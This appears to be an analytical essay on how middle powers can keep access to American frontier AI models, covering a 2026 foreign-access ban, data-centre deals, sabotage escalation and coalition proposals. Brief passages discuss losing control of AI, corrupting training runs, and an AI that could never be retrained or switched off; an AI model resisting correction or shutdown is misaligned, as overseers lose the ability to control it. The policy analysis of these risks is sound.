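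Whether the order was abandonment depends on what foreign users had been led to expect. Leicht argued in the interview that it didn't discriminate against allies, because Americans had lost Fable 5 too. That was true of Fable 5, but Mythos 5 came back to American institutions first, though The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5* notes that their foreign staff could use it. The episode lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Its main lesson for allies is how quickly Washington could act. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reported that Canada's government had received access to Mythos earlier the same month.

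In *Cut Off*, Leicht predicts that such restrictions will become normal for three reasons. Developers and governments will want to keep dangerous abilities from criminals and stop rivals from copying models through their outputs. Chips are scarce, so foreign customers compete with American ones, unlike buyers of ordinary software. The US government may also use access as leverage in unrelated disputes, and it has already brought food standards into technology talks with Britain.

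How much a cut-off would hurt is also disputed. A UN scientific panel said in November that countries can adapt openly available models or build narrower ones, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Such models should be good enough to translate tax forms, but they may not be enough to defend a bank against attackers with a better model, which is the kind of case that worries Leicht.

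### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* starts from the more extreme forecast that once AI can do most AI research, the leading state's advantage will keep growing until it can overpower every other state. In that scenario, a middle power can't win the race or stop it alone. It can ally with one superpower and hope that the superpower wins and then respects its sovereignty, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager".

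For an ally to be safe relying on its patron's AI, the patron must build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war with its rival. Even then, the ally would have no recourse if the patron violated its sovereignty. An ordinary patron has to consider that it may need the ally's harbour again or that the ally may change sides. A patron that could overpower everyone would have neither worry, so nothing would make it keep the promises it made during the race.

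This is a strong argument against the race but a weaker one against taking sides, because a neutral country would also suffer if a superpower lost control of its AI or the superpowers went to war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the superpowers avoid both disasters with probability 0.5, and that the patron then wins with probability 0.6. Suppose also that the winner respects the sovereignty of its own ally with probability 0.8, of a neutral country with probability 0.5 and of its rival's ally with probability 0.2. The patron's ally then keeps its sovereignty with probability 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.28, compared with 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a neutral country.

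Taking sides therefore gains the ally 3 percentage points. Raising the chance of avoiding disaster from 50 to 60 per cent would gain a neutral country 5 points and the ally nearly 6. A middle power with any influence over how the race is run should probably use it to reduce the risk of disaster, unless that influence comes from taking sides.

The forecast may also be wrong. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* accepts that outcomes are much harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate its own research.

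### Data centres in return for access

Forethought wants middle powers to bargain while the United States still needs their help against China. The middle powers could let American companies build data centres on their territory, or invest in those companies, in return for guaranteed access to the best models.

Leicht has worked out the data-centre version in more detail. A host would offer cheap energy and quick permits, and the developer would promise in writing to sell there whatever it sells at home. If the developer broke the promise, the host could cut off the power and leave it with an expensive, useless building. The data centre works rather like the hostages Greek cities once exchanged. Leicht thinks developers would want about a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years, which many countries would struggle to build.

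No existing deal includes such a guarantee, as far as he knows. The United Arab Emirates struggled even to persuade Washington to let it import the chips. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is more positive about the same deal, and credits the Emirates with using their money and energy to gain access to advanced models. Both accounts can be right, because a country can have access without being sure of keeping it. Later in 2026, tbreak reported that customers in the Emirates could buy Fable 5.1, but that access to Mythos 5.1 was more limited.

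A company can't promise access that its government may forbid. The June order applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, so a contract would not have let Anthropic keep serving them. Leicht responds that companies with billions of dollars invested abroad would lobby Washington for exemptions. That might work in a trade dispute, but he concedes that for models like Mythos a country would also have to meet American security standards, including limits on its companies' ties with China.

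Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that Europe would become more dependent if it offered American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks and then tied its industry to their models. This is a strong objection, because the more a country's firms rely on a model, the more Washington can demand in return for continued access. Forethought sees the same reliance as protection, since the developer would lose more revenue by cutting the country off. But the developer would bear that loss, and in June the US government made the decision about access.

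As a fallback, Forethought suggests that countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment could threaten to sell them to China if Washington withheld its AI models. In Zagare and Kilgour's model, a protégé that can change sides gets firmer support from its patron. But a country would have to build ties with China before the threat became believable, and if Wired was right about SK Telecom, such ties can lead to a country losing access to American models.

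Two further proposals are for a time when the United States has pulled far ahead. Allies could demand kill switches on American data centres, to use if Washington withdrew access. Or the United States could design its superintelligence to refuse to help subjugate other countries. Forethought acknowledges that this refusal would bind Washington only if it could never retrain, replace or switch off the system, so the United States would have to give a machine lasting military and political power. Inspectors would also have to judge whether people could ever regain control, which is much harder than checking what a program does.

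### What a host might suffer

A data centre that secures a country's access to AI may also attract an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a superpower would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival achieve dominance or lose control of its AI. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

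Their ladder of escalation begins with spying on developers, followed by covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, and then open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them. The next step is physical attacks on the same buildings, and the last is threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, though they say above-ground data centres can't currently be defended against hypersonic missiles.

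These papers focus on superpowers and contain little about the countries that host their data centres, but their arguments imply risks for those hosts. A rival might prefer to attack an American data centre in a third country, because that would be less likely to start a war than an attack on American soil. An attack on the data centre's power supply could also black out nearby towns. The host's defence pact might not help, since it may cover armed attack but not a corrupted training run. And if a host bears part of the danger, the patron has less reason to slow down AI development, which is a form of moral hazard.

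Suppose a data-centre deal lowers the host country's yearly chance of losing access to AI from 20 to 10 per cent. If losing access would do the host 5 units of harm, the deal prevents an expected 0.5 units a year. If an attack would do 50 units of harm, the deal does more harm than good once it raises the yearly chance of an attack by more than 1 percentage point.

That chance depends on what the data centre does. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to spare centres that only run consumer services, and Leicht's proposed deals are mostly for running models rather than training them. But the rival has to believe that the centre is used this way. A host could help by admitting inspectors, if the American company allowed it. It could also insist on a remote site, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend for all large data centres, though a small, crowded country may not have one.

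Refusing to host data centres doesn't remove the danger of sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues also list tampering at chip factories among its possible forms, which would expose Taiwan even if it ran few AI models.

This is all still a forecast. They cite no attack on a data centre, and their nearest precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme. Iran's strikes on several Gulf states in 2026 are more recent evidence that an adversary may respond to a superpower's attack by striking the superpower's partners.

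### Written terms and ways out

Chatham House assumes that middle powers will stay dependent on other countries' AI, and describes four strategies for doing so while being aware of the risks. A country can combine these strategies.

| Strategy | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise in something others need | The Netherlands, home of the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines | Large investment in a niche that may lose its value |
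| Align with one superpower | The United Arab Emirates | Little room to manoeuvre if the patron's priorities change |
| Share resources with other middle powers | The European Union | Members must trust one another and accept common discipline |
| Hedge between suppliers | Japan and Singapore | Expensive to run, and may make every supplier suspicious |

A country that aligns should get the terms in writing, including guarantees of access and the conditions under which either side may suspend them. It should also keep enough domestic experts to judge foreign systems and to replace them if the relationship breaks down.

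Written terms would have the same weakness as defence pacts with escape clauses. Washington would almost certainly insist on an exception for national security, which it cited in June. A requirement to give reasons or a month's notice might be easier to obtain, and the notice would give hospitals and banks time to switch.

The ability to switch models probably matters more than the wording. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese models with downloadable weights are already good enough for most business tasks and cost a fraction as much as American ones. Once a country has copied a model onto its own machines, nobody can easily withdraw it, but the developer can stop publishing new versions. Leicht thinks Chinese companies may be starting to do so.

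Some governments avoid clearly choosing a side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes South Korea, Singapore and India delaying commitments, aligning on some issues and not others, and mediating between rival approaches to AI regulation. Like an ambiguous patron, an ambiguous protégé keeps its options open, but it may be among the last to get access to a restricted model.

### A coalition of middle powers

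Conjecture and ControlAI, two AI safety organisations, want middle powers to prevent superintelligence through a binding agreement. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with countries outside it. As those countries' research became more dangerous, members would move to sanctions and then to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence. The agreement would take effect once its members represented 20 per cent of both the world's economy and its population.

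Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, calls this plan an honest account of what constraining Washington would take, but thinks it could not work. Each member would gain a great deal by defecting, since the United States could offer it guaranteed access to models and lower tariffs to leave. The others, expecting this, would hesitate to take risks for the group. The plan also has no safe way out, because a government that began to doubt it would already have antagonised its main protector. European governments are choosing their quarrels with Washington carefully because they fear retaliation.

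Leicht points to the European Union's AI Act, whose enforcement has been repeatedly delayed, and expects American companies to enlist their government whenever a rule becomes too burdensome. But his evidence comes from regulation and UN appeals, which threatened the United States with very little. No middle power has tried refusing to sell the United States the machines that make advanced chips. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage, though he thinks using it would be economically suicidal. A coalition would use it only if its members feared superintelligence more than they feared a depression, and few governments show any sign of this.

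His argument is much weaker against coalitions with smaller aims. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve some choice by acting together, even though none can match the superpowers alone. Chatham House suggests that they share information about AI-assisted cyberattacks, form joint response teams and negotiate with AI companies as a bloc. Members would risk little by joining, so Washington would have less to offer them in return for leaving.

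In the most ambitious version, the countries would build a frontier model together. Leicht puts the cost at roughly $500 billion over four years, which Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford between them. He considers it their only way to be certain of frontier access, but the project would have no clear customers, and Washington could press the participants to stop. He doubts that any treasury would currently agree to pay its share.
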